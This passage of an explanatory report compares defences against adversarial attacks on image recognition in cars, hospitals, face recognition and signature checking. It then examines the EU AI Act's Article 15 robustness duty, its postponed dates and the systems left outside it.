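| Cars | Several sensors, memory for signs | Hiding objects from the camera | False signs, or objects that fool several sensors |
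| Hospitals | Signed image files | Changing a scan after capture | Tampering with the camera or scanner |
| Face recognition | Supervised capture | Impersonation and doctored reference photographs | Evading cameras in the street |
| Signatures | Human review | Visible noise and false rejections | A better imitation |

Digitally signing scans in hospitals comes closest to solving the problem. An attacker who knows how the check works can't sign an altered scan without the secret key. Signing also requires no retraining of the model and doesn't change its accuracy on clean scans. But it does little against a dishonest clinic that operates its own camera.

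Extra sensors in cars give no such guarantee. Lidar can help confirm that a pedestrian is in the road, but it is less useful for checking what is on a sign, so a map of known signs might be a better second source for that.

For face recognition, image capture supervised by a guard or clerk, who can ask the wearer to remove an adversarial pattern, works whatever pattern the attacker has computed. The defence that digitally replaces a worn mask is less certain to work, because its designers did not test it against an adaptive attack.

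A bank clerk who reviewed only the signatures that the software rejects would miss any forgeries it accepts. Reviewing every approved cheque as well would defeat the purpose of the software, so the bank would probably review only those for large payments.

### The EU AI Act's robustness duty

The EU AI Act requires protection against adversarial examples, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, these systems must resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their outputs by exploiting vulnerabilities. Developers must, where appropriate, take measures to prevent, detect and respond to "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". That description fits both universal perturbations and adversarial patches. It is less clear whether a clinic that perturbs images it is entitled to submit would count as an unauthorised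 third party.

*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) distinguishes adversarial changes from natural ones, such as a difference between the training data and the images a system processes in use. Article 15 of the Act covers attacks separately from errors and faults, for which it suggests backup systems as one remedy. In a car, a second sensor could help with both faults and attacks.

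The article doesn't set a minimum success rate under attack or require adaptive testing. Developers must state their system's accuracy in its instructions, but the article doesn't say whether this includes accuracy under attack. A developer could therefore report a result like the rectifying network's 97.5% without testing the defence against an attacker who knows it. The Commission has to encourage benchmarks, which could eventually close this gap.

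These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because technical standards were late. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include some kinds of biometrics, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), these dates are fixed, whether or not the standards are ready.

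Medical devices fall under the 2028 date. Vehicle approval rules, however, are in a separate part of Annex I, according to the list of laws reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, and the Act mostly does not apply directly to products in that part. The EU plans to add equivalent requirements to the vehicle rules, but the 2026 regulation sets no date for this.

The European Commission's *Biometrics* guidance classes remote identification as high-risk, such as searching stadium camera footage for the faces of known offenders. It excludes phone unlocking, bank logins and access control at secure offices, so the robustness duty will not cover the doors and remote checks where impersonation is most useful. The guidance also excludes biometric verification, so the duty probably would not cover software that checks a signature against one customer's record. Thermal cameras that only detect whether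 a person is present are not high-risk under the biometrics rules either, although a patch could hide an intruder from them.

Many existing systems will also be exempt, because the duties apply to a system already in use before the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change, so a police force could use an older face recognition system until then without meeting Article 15.
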